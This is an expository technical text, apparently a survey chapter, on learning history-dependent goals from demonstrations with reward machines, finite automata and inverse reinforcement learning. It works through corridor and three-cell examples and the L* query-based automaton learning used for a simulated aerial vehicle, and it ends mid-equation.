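# Learning history-dependent goals from demonstrations with reward machines and automata

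## Reward functions, demonstrations and automata

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the reward. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples of tasks that people do easily but would struggle to express as a formula. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the field to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. The largest real-world application they know of is a Google Maps model of travellers' route preferences, which has 360 million parameters and was trained on 110 million trips.

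Most IRL methods assume that the reward depends only on the current situation, but in many everyday tasks it also depends on what happened earlier. For example, a robot that has to fetch a cup of coffee and bring it to an office should be rewarded for reaching the office only if it has the coffee, although it is standing in the same place either way. Researchers have used finite automata and the closely related reward machines to keep track of this history, and a small body of work now tries to learn such machines from recorded behaviour.

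A small version of the coffee task is enough to define all the concepts used in that work. A robot moves along a corridor of three cells, with a coffee counter (C) at the left end, a hallway (H) in the middle and an office (O) at the right end. It starts in the hallway and can move left or right; pushing against an end wall leaves it where it is. It gets coffee by stepping onto the counter cell. Delivering coffee to the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and everything else earns 0. The best plan is to move left once and then right twice.

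### Rewards that depend only on the present

The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $\langle S, A, p, r, \gamma\rangle$. $S$ is a finite set of states and $A$ is a finite set of actions. $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that transition, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In the corridor, $S$ is {C, H, O} and every move succeeds. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy maximises the expected discounted return, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$. Discounting makes later rewards worth less, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a delivery on the third move is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ at the start.

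The Q-function measures how good an action is in the long run. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

A reward of the form $r(s,a,s')$ is Markovian because it depends only on the current transition. The coffee task does not fit this form, because moving from the hallway into the office should earn a reward of 1 if the robot has visited the counter and 0 otherwise, but $r(H, \text{right}, O)$ can only have one value. A policy that depends only on the current state has the same problem, since the robot in the hallway should move left if it doesn't have the coffee yet and right if it does. Memoryless IRL, which learns a reward on environment states alone, therefore does badly on ordered tasks.

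Whether a reward is Markovian depends on the choice of states. Adding one bit to the state for "holding coffee" makes the reward Markovian again, and the automata do more or less this. But a learner that has only watched an expert does not know which bit to add.

### Why behaviour underdetermines the reward

An IRL method starts from an MDP without its reward and a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. It has to return a reward that explains the demonstrations, but many rewards do. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. This set always includes a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal and so doesn't explain why the expert behaved as it did. A solver that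 only has to satisfy the constraints defining the set may return a constant reward.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the optimal policy, and neither does potential-based shaping, which replaces $r(s,a,s')$ with $r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for any function $\Phi$ on states. Gleave and Toyer distinguish these cases from ambiguity that matters, where two rewards fit the demonstrations equally well but have different optimal actions in states the expert never visited.

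A second difficulty is that human experts make mistakes. An MDP generally has a deterministic optimal policy, so a single suboptimal action would contradict an otherwise good hypothesis about the reward. IRL methods therefore assume a particular kind of noise in the expert's actions, and two noise models cover nearly all the cases of interest here.

The Boltzmann model makes better actions exponentially more likely. In the form that Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, use,

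$$P(a|s,R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,a',R)}},$$

where $R$ is the hypothesised reward and $\alpha$ measures how rational the expert is. Consider the robot in the hallway with coffee in hand. Going right is worth 1, and going left is worth 0.81, because it can still turn round and deliver two moves later. At $\alpha = 0$ the expert tosses a coin. At $\alpha = 5$ it goes right 72 per cent of the time, and at $\alpha = 50$ practically always. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of such terms and the transition probabilities, and the latter drop out of any comparison between rewards because they are the same for all of them. Bayesian IRL combines this likelihood with a prior over rewards to get a posterior, $P(R|\mathcal{D}) \propto P(\mathcal{D}|R)\,P(R)$, where $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the demonstrations.

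Maximum entropy IRL puts the noise into the expert's objective. The expert maximises discounted reward plus a bonus of $\sigma$ times the entropy of its policy at each step, so that it gains a little from acting randomly. The Bellman equation then becomes "soft", with a smooth function in place of the maximum:

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

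The expert's policy is $\pi(a|s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\sigma}$. To learn a reward, the algorithm solves these equations for its current guess and obtains a policy. It compares how often certain features of the environment occur under that policy and in the demonstrations, raises the reward on features that are more frequent in the demonstrations, and repeats. Gleave and Toyer show that, for a reward linear in those features, each such update is a gradient step on the likelihood of the demonstrations. They also warn against an older shortcut that makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its return. This is exact when moves are deterministic but otherwise favours risky behaviour.

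The two policies have the same form, with $\sigma$ in place of $1/\alpha$, but their Q-values differ. The Boltzmann model's Q-value assumes that the expert acts optimally from the next move on, whereas the soft Q-value includes all the later randomness and the entropy bonuses it earns. In the corridor with $\sigma = 0.2$, the counterpart of $\alpha = 5$, each move earns a bonus of up to $0.2 \ln 2 \approx 0.14$, and the bonuses stop when the delivery ends the episode. Solving the soft equations gives an expert who, when in the hallway with the coffee, walks away from the office 64 per cent of the time. Rawat and Rust note that soft and ordinary values coincide as $\sigma$ goes to zero, so the discrepancy disappears in that limit.

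Real people may not behave in either way. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anybody would care about the entropy of their own policy. Economists derive the same softmax formula for inference from a different account of the expert. They assume that people always choose what is best for them, based partly on factors the observer cannot see.

### Labels, automata and reward machines

Making the reward depend on history starts with choosing which events to track. A labelling function $L: S \to \Sigma$ maps each state to a label for the task-relevant event that holds there. In the corridor, $L(C) = c$, $L(O) = o$, and the hallway has an empty label, written "–". The sequence of labels along a trajectory is its trace. The good plan of left, right, right produces the trace c, –, o, and the useless plan of right, left, left produces o, –, c.

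A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) sorts traces into two piles. It is a tuple $\langle U, u_0, \Sigma, \delta, F\rangle$ with a finite set $U$ of nodes, a starting node $u_0$, the alphabet of labels $\Sigma$, a transition function $\delta: U \times \Sigma \to U$ and a set $F$ of accepting nodes. It reads the trace one label at a time, moves to a new node according to $\delta$, and accepts if it finishes in $F$. Such a yes-or-no rule on whole traces is a task specification. (Automata theory speaks of "states" here. "Node" is the word that Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, use to keep them apart from the states of the environment.)

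A reward machine has nodes and transitions of the same sort and pays out a number at every step. It is a tuple $\langle U, u_0, \Sigma, \delta_u, \delta_r\rangle$, where $\delta_u: U \times \Sigma \to U$ moves the node and $\delta_r: U \times \Sigma \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward. For the coffee task three nodes are enough:

| Node | reads c | reads o | reads – |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: no coffee yet | go to $u_1$, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
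| $u_1$: carrying coffee | stay, reward 0 | go to $u_2$, reward 1 | stay, reward 0 |
| $u_2$: delivered | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |

Deleting the rewards and setting $F = \{u_2\}$ gives the DFA for the same task. It accepts c, –, o and rejects o, –, c.

The definition of a reward machine varies between papers. In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, whose group had introduced the idea two years earlier, let several events hold at once and let each node output an entire reward function on transitions. They call a machine that outputs plain numbers a simple reward machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) attaches the reward to the pair of nodes before and after a step. These differences seldom matter for what follows.

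Reward machines cannot express every history-dependent reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a one-node machine of their general kind covers every Markovian reward, and that more nodes cover any reward that distinguishes histories by a finite set of regular expressions. Machines cannot express rewards that require unbounded counting, because that would need infinitely many nodes. A machine that reads only labels is also limited by what the labels distinguish. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an office example in which several states share the labels for "coffee" and "office", but only a particular pickup and a particular destination count. Two trajectories can then have the same label trace but different rewards, so no machine over those labels can express the task, whatever its size.

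The ambiguity of IRL also applies to reward machines. If $\Phi$ is 0.5 at $u_1$ and 0 at the other nodes, applying the shaping formula to the table above with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives a new machine whose rewards are 0.45 for picking up the coffee, $-0.05$ for each further step of carrying it, and 0.5 for delivering it. The new machine seems to reflect different priorities, but its optimal behaviour is the same. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent in a given environment when they lead to the same optimal behaviour there. Demonstrations from that environment cannot be used to distinguish such machines.

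### The product

The machine and the environment combine into a single larger MDP, the product. Its states are pairs $(s,u)$ of an environment state and a node, and its actions are the same as before. When the robot takes action $a$ in $(s,u)$, the environment draws $s'$ from $p(s'|s,a)$ as usual. The machine then reads the label of $s'$ and moves to $u' = \delta_u(u, L(s'))$. Since that second step involves no chance,

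$$p'\big((s',u')\,|\,(s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s'|s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u,L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the reward for the step is $\delta_r(u, L(s'))$.

The corridor has three states and the machine three nodes, which makes nine pairs, and the robot can reach only five of them. Four come before delivery:

| Product state | Situation | Best move | Value at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
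|---|---|---|---|
| (H, $u_0$) | hallway, no coffee | left | 0.81 |
| (O, $u_0$) | office, no coffee | left | 0.729 |
| (C, $u_1$) | counter, coffee | right | 0.9 |
| (H, $u_1$) | hallway, coffee | right | 1 |

The fifth is (O, $u_2$), where the episode ends. The hallway now appears twice, with a different best move each time. The move from hallway to office also appears twice, with reward 0 from $u_0$ and reward 1 from $u_1$. The reward is Markovian on the product because the current node and the label of the next state determine it. The node records everything in the past that still affects future reward, so two histories that end at the same node and in the same state have the same possible future rewards.

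Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, observe that trajectories in the environment and in the product correspond one to one because the automaton is deterministic. Any standard algorithm, including either of the IRL methods above, can therefore run on the product unchanged, provided the current node is known. A learner that has the machine can feed it the trace and read off the node at each step. If the machine is unknown, the demonstrations show that the robot is in the hallway, but not which of the product's two hallway states it is in.

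### Rewards, answers and behaviour as evidence

How hard it is to recover the reward machine depends on whether the learner sees the rewards, gets answers to its questions, or sees only behaviour.

Rewards are by far the most informative. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, use $L^*$, Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton by querying its output on chosen input sequences. Their agent answers each query by trying to experience the sequence and recording the rewards it receives. In their treasure-hunting example, finding a map, hiring a guide, reaching the treasure and selling it to a jeweller earns rewards of 10, 70, 95 and 180, whereas going from the map straight to the jeweller and then to the treasure earns 10, 0 and 0. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) takes traces of observations, actions and rewards, along with a given labelling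 function and maximum number of nodes, and searches for the machine that best predicts what comes next. Abate and colleagues treat the node as the hidden part of a hidden Markov model, estimate the product from observed states and zero-or-one rewards, and then distil an automaton from it. All three methods rely on rewards, which a demonstration lacks. A robot that receives rewards can enter the office without coffee and get 0, then return with coffee and get 1. Because the same move earned two different rewards, the machine must have at least two nodes. A demonstration contains neither reward, and a competent expert will rarely make the visit without coffee.

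A learner can also ask a teacher whether a trace it proposes, such as "office, then coffee", completes the task. With enough answers, $L^*$ can reconstruct the DFA without seeing a reward. Topper and colleagues regard these answers as another form of reward information, which seems fair, since a "yes" is equivalent to a reward of 1 when the reward is binary. This approach also requires a person who can judge arbitrary traces, including odd ones that no expert would produce.

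A learner that sees only behaviour has to work from the expert's choices. The expert in the corridor goes left from the hallway, then right from the same place two moves later. A memoryless expert could do that only by chance or indifference, while an expert keeping track of the coffee would do it every time. The behaviour is therefore indirect evidence for a second node, and its strength depends on the noise model. Shehab and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier work that had formalised and solved the problem of learning reward machines this way, though Topper and colleagues had proposed a Bayesian search for it in 2024.

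The methods also differ in how much structure they build into what they learn. A flat reward has the least, with one number per environment state and no memory. A reward on the product adds memory by giving each pair of state and node its own number. Those numbers may vary from cell to cell for no identifiable reason, and they apply only to the building where they were learned. In a building of a hundred cells, the coffee task would need three hundred of them. The machine itself would still need only nine table entries, because automata and reward machines attach their rules to labels. Abate and colleagues want this property so that they can transfer a learned task to a new environment. A plain DFA keeps the order of events but does not record the size of the rewards.

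A formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, is at the far end. For the corridor, it would amount to "eventually coffee, and after that eventually the office". A person can read and check such a formula without drawing a diagram. As Abate and colleagues point out, the usual logics for finite traces translate into finite automata, so a formula is easier to read than an automaton but no more expressive.

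## How memoryless inverse reinforcement learning fails on an ordered task

In the coffee corridor, the expert passes through the hallway twice and makes a different choice each time. With a slightly longer task, we can calculate by hand what a memoryless learner infers from such behaviour.

### Three cells and seven moves

Three cells, L, M and R, lie in a row. The agent starts in M and must visit L, R, L and R, in that order, within seven moves. From L or R it can only move back to M, so it has four decisions to make, on its first, third, fifth and seventh moves. Every move succeeds, and the episode is short enough to ignore discounting. The task takes all seven moves, so only one trajectory completes it.

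An expert leaves M twice to the left and twice to the right. A memoryless policy goes left from M with the same probability $p$ on every visit, so it gives the demonstration a probability of $p^2(1-p)^2$. This is largest at $p = 1/2$, so the best memoryless fit goes left or right with equal probability.

There is also a reward for which tossing a coin is the right thing to do. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every available move some probability, and set $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s)$. Suppose that the soft value $V$ is 0 everywhere. The soft Bellman equations, with $\sigma = 1$, then give

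$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + \gamma \cdot 0 = \log \pi(a|s), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\log \pi(a|s)} = \log 1 = 0.$$

The supposition is consistent, and the soft-optimal policy $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$ equals $\pi$. In the three-cell task, this reward is $\log \tfrac12 \approx -0.69$ for either move out of M and 0 for the moves back.

Maximum entropy IRL stops adjusting the reward once the learned policy reproduces the feature counts of the demonstrations. The coin-tossing policy leaves M twice in each direction on average, which matches the expert, so the fit would be perfect by this measure. But the policy has only a 1/16 probability of completing the task, because four tosses must come out in the one correct order.

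The learned reward also contains no information about the task. Both moves out of M earn the same reward, so a reward of zero everywhere would produce the same 50/50 choice between them. IRL methods are usually designed to avoid a constant reward because it is a degenerate solution, but no better solution is available here.

More demonstrations don't help, because a thousand of them contain two thousand exits in each direction and the estimate stays at one half. In Bayesian IRL, the extra data would only concentrate the posterior on rewards under which both directions are equally good for the expert. A different objective wouldn't help either, because no memoryless policy can have a success rate above 1/16, the maximum of $p^2(1-p)^2$. A deterministic memoryless policy never succeeds, because it leaves M on the same side every time.

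### Adding memory to the state

Adding a "visited" bit for each end, which switches from 0 to 1 when the agent first touches that end, only partly solves the problem. The learner can now distinguish the first decision in M, where the bits are 00, from the second, where they are 10. But the bits are 11 at both the third and fourth decisions. The expert goes left at one and right at the other, so the best fit is again to choose each direction with probability 1/2. The learned policy therefore succeeds with probability 1/4.

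A machine that tracks progress removes the remaining ambiguity. It starts at node $u_0$ and moves to $u_1$ when it reads L, to $u_2$ on the next R, to $u_3$ on the next L and to $u_4$ on the last R.

| State description | The four decisions in M | Best policy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell only | M, M, M, M | toss a coin each time | 1/16 |
| Cell and visited bits | M00, M10, M11, M11 | left, right, then toss a coin twice | 1/4 |
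| Cell and progress node | M$u_0$, M$u_1$, M$u_2$, M$u_3$ | left, right, left, right | 1 |

A soft policy never gives a move a probability of exactly zero, so the last figure is a limit that the learner approaches as the learned rewards grow. The gap widens quickly as the task gets longer. With ten alternating touches, the success rate is 1 in 1,024 for the bare cells, 1 in 256 with visited bits, and still 100% with a counter.

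The three rows use the same demonstrations and IRL objective and differ only in the state description, so the description must cause the failures in the first two. Experiments support this. In *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) found that two standard IRL methods learned to reach a single location in an office grid but failed on all four ordered tasks. In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) gave one of their baselines memory bits, and it fell furthest behind their automaton-based method on complicated tasks, such as long sequences with repeated subgoals.

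A machine with two nodes, one for "touch L next" and one for "touch R next", also works if it gives a reward of 1 for each touch made in turn. Over seven moves, its optimal behaviour is the same as the counter's. The demonstrations show that the expert remembers something, but not whether it is counting to four or just alternating.

### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

In the example, the learner has to infer the task from behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies a designer who already knows the task and wants to convey it through a Markovian reward. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. A reward expresses the task if the resulting values respect it. For a set of acceptable policies, this means that they all have the same value from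 the start state and every other policy has a lower one. The paper proves that each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markovian reward expresses.

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one of the states. In the version with trajectories, each trajectory has two steps, one in each state. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the discounted rewards in the second. The good trajectories earn $x_1 + y_2$ and $x_2 + y_1$, and the bad ones earn $x_1 + y_1$ and $x_2 + y_2$. Both pairs have the same total, so the good trajectories cannot both earn more than both bad ones. A more natural example is the instruction to "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies satisfy it, but no Markovian reward ranks exactly those four above all the others.

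These cases don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express, and the share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists.

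Abel and colleagues rank only policies that are deterministic functions of the current state. In their two-state counterexample, a memoryless agent can follow either of the two acceptable policies, and a Markovian reward can make either one optimal by itself. The difficulty is making both optimal and no others. In the three-cell task, however, no function from cells to moves succeeds, so there is no acceptable policy of this kind to reward. A memoryless agent would fail even if it received the correct reward at every step.

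The task can still be stated as an ordering of trajectories, with the successful one above all the others, but no Markovian reward produces that ordering, so it is another example of what they prove. If each trajectory is named by the ends it touches, the successful one is LRLR. A Markovian reward gives one value to every trip out to L and back and one value to every trip out to R and back, and any discounting shrinks both equally as time passes. If the left trip is worth more, LLLR beats LRLR, because they differ only in the second trip. If the right trip is worth more, RRRR beats LRLR. If the two are worth the same, LRLR ties with LLLR.

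These limits depend on the choice of states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) interprets the result as a restriction on rewards that are Markovian in the state space in which the task was posed, so the designer can still enlarge that space. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines and linear temporal logic can each induce a policy ordering that Markovian rewards cannot.

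Abel and colleagues set history-based rewards aside partly because the number of possible histories grows too quickly with their length for such rewards to be a sensible learning target. In the three-cell task, the agent can face a decision in M after any of 15 histories, which the counter reduces to four nodes. Finding such a compression is the hard part for a learner that has only demonstrations.

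### Chains of subgoals

Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, look for the compression in the expert's movements. Their method, hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the task is a fixed but unknown sequence of subgoals, each of which is a region the robot has to reach. It finds the regions in three steps:

1. It slides a short window along each demonstration and fits a mixture of Gaussians to the contents of all the windows. Within one component of the mixture, the motion follows a roughly linear rule.
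2. It marks a transition wherever the best-fitting component changes, for instance where a car stops pulling forward and starts to reverse.
3. It clusters the transitions from all the demonstrations and treats each cluster as a subgoal.

With $k$ subgoals, the method adds $k$ bits to the state. Bit $i$ can switch on only if bit $i-1$ is already on, so the bits track progress through the sequence, unlike bits that only record whether each subgoal has been visited. Maximum entropy IRL then runs on the enlarged state. The learned reward is a weighted sum of the ordinary features and the progress bits.

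This would solve the three-cell task only if the clustering uses time as well as position. Krishnan and colleagues describe the clusters as regions of space and time, but the clustering procedure they list uses only the position in feature space. With position alone, both touches of L fall into one cluster, so the method has only two bits and the success rate is again 1/4. Adding time can separate the two touches and give the method a full counter, but the robot would then have to roughly match the demonstrator's timing.

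The most informative experiment is a simulated parallel-parking task with five demonstrations, in which a successful park earns a reward of 1. When the state included the car's speed, the best average reward during training was 0.97 with the hierarchical method and 0.95 with ordinary maximum entropy IRL. When Krishnan and colleagues hid the speed, the hierarchical method still reached 0.96, but ordinary IRL reached only 0.44. Ordinary IRL was nearly as good when the state contained what the task needed, as the three-cell example would suggest. They also tried using the subgoals without any IRL, rewarding the car for being close to the next subgoal, and this reached 0.93 with the speed hidden. Most of the gain in that setting therefore seems to come from keeping track of progress rather than from the learned reward.

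A simpler form of memory is a sliding window that adds the last few states to the current one. In the three-cell task, a window of one earlier cell is enough, because an agent that has just come from L should go right. But if the agent had to wait in M for a hundred moves before each trip, the window would have to extend back to before the wait to show which end the agent had visited last. Krishnan and colleagues built a two-room task in which a window was long enough to work, and their method converged about as fast as learning with the window.

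The hierarchical method can also find too many subgoals. It did so in a pinball game, where every bounce off an obstacle looked like a change of rule.

Its main limitation is that a task has to be a single chain of subgoals. As Memarian and colleagues point out, some tasks can be completed by more than one sequence of subgoals. Suppose a robot has to collect coffee and mail, in either order, before going to the office. A chain has to put one of them first. If the coffee comes first in the chain, a robot that picks up the mail first gets no credit for it and has to go back for the mail after getting the coffee. An automaton would have two arrows leaving the starting node, one for each order.

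The progress bits also can't represent lost progress, because they never switch off. A robot that spills the coffee has to go back for more, but its bits would still record the coffee as collected. An automaton can handle the spill with just an arrow back to an earlier node. An automaton can also loop, so it can represent a patrol that goes on indefinitely, which a chain of $k$ subgoals can't because it ends. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only sequential tasks with deterministic progress and leave other hierarchies to future work.

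### Subgoals without an order

In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How (2012) had earlier dropped the assumption that one reward function explains the whole demonstration. They divided the recorded state–action pairs into groups, each with its own simple reward. In the basic version, this reward is a positive constant at one state, the subgoal, and zero everywhere else. The expert chooses each action by the Boltzmann model, as if the current subgoal were its only goal.

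The algorithm infers the number of groups using a prior called the Chinese restaurant process, under which a pair joins an existing group with probability proportional to that group's size and starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant. This prior favours a small number of subgoals. The algorithm alternates between resampling the subgoal of each group and resampling the group of each pair. It considers only states the demonstrator visited as possible subgoals, so it can solve the planning problem for each of them once, at the start.

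The method of Michini and How handles behaviour that a single reward cannot explain. In one experiment on a 20-by-20 grid, the demonstrator visited three places in turn and then returned to its starting point. Three established IRL methods failed to converge to a policy that matched the demonstrations, but Michini and How's method recovered all four subgoals, including the starting point.

It would also explain the three-cell demonstration well. The two exits to the left belong to a subgoal at L, the two exits to the right belong to a subgoal at R, and the three moves back to M are compatible with either, so every action now makes sense. But the explanation leaves out the order. The model treats the pairs as exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them doesn't change their probability, so it gives the exits the same probability in the order left, left, right, right as in the order left, right,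 left, right.

This matters when predicting or reproducing the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in a new state, the model's probability for each subgoal depends only on how often that subgoal occurred in the demonstrations, regardless of where the agent is. In the three-cell task, drawing subgoals with these probabilities again makes the agent leave M on either side with roughly equal probability. Michini and How propose picking the most likely subgoal instead, which would send the agent out of M on the same side all four times. Šošić and colleagues' own model lets subgoal assignments depend on place or time, and other models allow the reward to switch during an episode.

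Michini and How mention the alternative of following the subgoals as waypoints in the order the demonstrator reached them. This solves the three-cell task. Šošić and colleagues discuss a fuller version of the idea, from 2015, and argue that it has several weaknesses. The order enters only after the subgoals have been inferred, so the inference easily treats noise in the demonstration as a change of goal. The procedure needs a measure of distance between states, which is hard to define when states aren't physical locations. It also cannot combine several demonstrations that don't line up in time.

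Waypoints are also a fixed list, so they share the main limitation of the hierarchical method. A robot that should go to the mail room only if the office has asked for its mail needs different lists on different days, and the waypoints include no rule for choosing between them.

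## Learning an automaton first and then a reward on the product

Unlike a list of waypoints, an automaton can branch and loop, but the learner must first obtain one. Memarian and colleagues learn the automaton by questioning the demonstrator, then learn a reward on the product of the environment and the automaton.

The test problem is a simulated aerial vehicle that flies over a map of square blocks, each holding an object such as a building, a tree, a barrel or a rock. A three-by-three patch is region 0 if more than six of its blocks are buildings. Trees, barrels and rocks define regions 1, 2 and 3 in the same way. The vehicle moves one block at a time in four directions and visits a region by flying over its centre. In task 3, the hardest of the three tasks, it must visit regions 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again, and it fails if it visits them in any other order. The DFA for this task has seven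 nodes: a starting node, one for each of the five visits, and a failure node with no exit.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin introduced the $L^*$ algorithm in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). It learns a DFA by putting membership and equivalence queries to a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular trace completes the task. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a trace that the automaton classifies wrongly. Membership queries alone are not enough, because infinitely many automata-recognisable tasks agree with any finite set of answers (University of Warsaw lecture notes).

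$L^*$ keeps the answers in an observation table with a row for each trace and a column for each continuation. Each cell records whether the trace followed by the continuation completes the task. If two traces have different rows, they must lead to different nodes, because some continuation completes the task after one but not the other. $L^*$ provisionally assigns traces with identical rows to the same node.

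A two-region version of the vehicle's task is small enough to work through by hand. The vehicle must visit region a, then region b, and nothing else, so only the trace ab completes the task.

$L^*$ first queries the empty trace ε and the traces a and b. The answer is "no" each time, so the first hypothesis has a single node and rejects every trace. The teacher then returns the counterexample ab.

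$L^*$ adds ab and its prefix a to the rows. So far ε and a have the same answer, but following each of them with b gives b, which fails, and ab, which succeeds. They can't share a node, so $L^*$ adds "then b" as a column:

| Trace | then nothing | then b |
|---|---|---|
| ε | no | no |
| a | no | yes |
| ab | yes | no |
| b, aa, aba, abb | no | no |

The three different rows give three nodes, and the last line supplies the missing transitions. The trace b has the same row as ε, so it leaves the automaton at its starting node, as do aa, aba and abb. The second hypothesis therefore returns to the start after every mistake, so it accepts the trace bab, which the real task rejects.

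The teacher returns bab as the next counterexample. $L^*$ adds it with its prefixes and finds another pair of traces that can't share a node. Following ε with ab completes the task, but following b with ab does not. This gives a third column:

| Trace | then nothing | then b | then ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | no | no | yes |
| a | no | yes | no |
| ab | yes | no | no |
| b and all other traces in the table | no | no | no |

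The fourth row is the failure node, and the third hypothesis is correct. The run takes three equivalence queries and 27 membership queries, and 26 of the 27 queried traces are failures.

Memarian and colleagues' algorithm made the same mistake before finding the right automaton. An intermediate automaton they show for task 3 accepts the correct sequence but also accepts 0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, although flying to region 2 straight after region 0 should have ended the attempt. Running $L^*$ by hand on task 3 gives a second hypothesis with the same fault. Until the table has a column for the whole sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, a failed trace has the same row as the empty trace, so a failed attempt leads back to the start node. The third hypothesis is correct, which agrees with the published result that the algorithm found the right automaton for every task in at most three iterations.

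The number of questions grows moderately with the size of the automaton. The University of Oxford lecture notes *DFA learning* give a bound of $m^2(1+k)$ membership queries for filling the table, where $m$ is the number of nodes and $k$ the number of labels. For seven nodes and four region types, the bound is 245, and processing the counterexamples adds a few more. A computer program acting as teacher could easily answer that many queries, but it would be a lot of work for a person who has to fly each sequence.

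### Answering by flying

For each membership query, Memarian and colleagues have the demonstrator fly the requested sequence of visits, and the environment shows whether it completes the task. If it does, the demonstrator flies the same sequence several more times, and these flights become the demonstrations for IRL. Failed flights are used only to answer the queries.

The algorithm answers the equivalence query without anyone having to inspect the automaton. It learns a reward using the hypothesised automaton, computes a policy from that reward and measures how often the policy completes the task in simulated flights. If the success rate is above a threshold, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it searches simulated flights for one on which the automaton and the environment give different results, and passes this to $L^*$ as a counterexample.

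This is a weaker check than a real equivalence query. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares equivalence queries with random sampling, which can establish only that a hypothesis is probably approximately correct. The vehicle's samples come from the learned policy, so they test the automaton only on the kinds of trace that policy produces. If the policy rarely departs from the right order, the samples will rarely reveal that an automaton wrongly lets the task restart after a mistake, and the algorithm could stop with that automaton. The error might then show up on a new map, where the planner takes a short route through a forbidden region because the automaton allows a restart afterwards.

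The check also works poorly at the beginning. On task 3, the first hypothesis rejects everything, so only a successful flight can refute it. But the algorithm has no successful demonstrations to learn a reward from yet, so its simulated flights would have to complete five visits in the right order by chance. Having the demonstrator provide one successful flight at the start would solve this problem.

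### A reward network that takes the node as input

Once the algorithm has a hypothesis automaton, it runs the automaton on the labels of each demonstration and pairs every environment state $s$ with the current node $q$ to form a product state $z = (s,q)$. It then learns a reward $R_\theta(z,a)$ by deep maximum entropy IRL, which uses a neural network with weights $\theta$ instead of a weighted sum of hand-made features.

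The network takes in the seven-by-seven block neighbourhood around the vehicle, with a code for the object on each block. Two convolutional layers reduce this to 200 numbers. The current node and the action are then added as one-hot vectors of length ten and four, and fully connected layers map the 214 numbers to a reward. Because the node is an input, the network can assign a patch of buildings a high reward at the start and on the last leg but a low one in between.

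This network takes the surroundings as input instead of the coordinates. Unlike a table of rewards on the product, it can therefore also provide rewards on a new map, where a planner can use them to compute a new policy.

The policy $\pi_\theta$ comes from the soft Bellman equations with $\sigma = 1$, solved on the product. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions,

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(a_{ij}|z_{ij}) + C,$$

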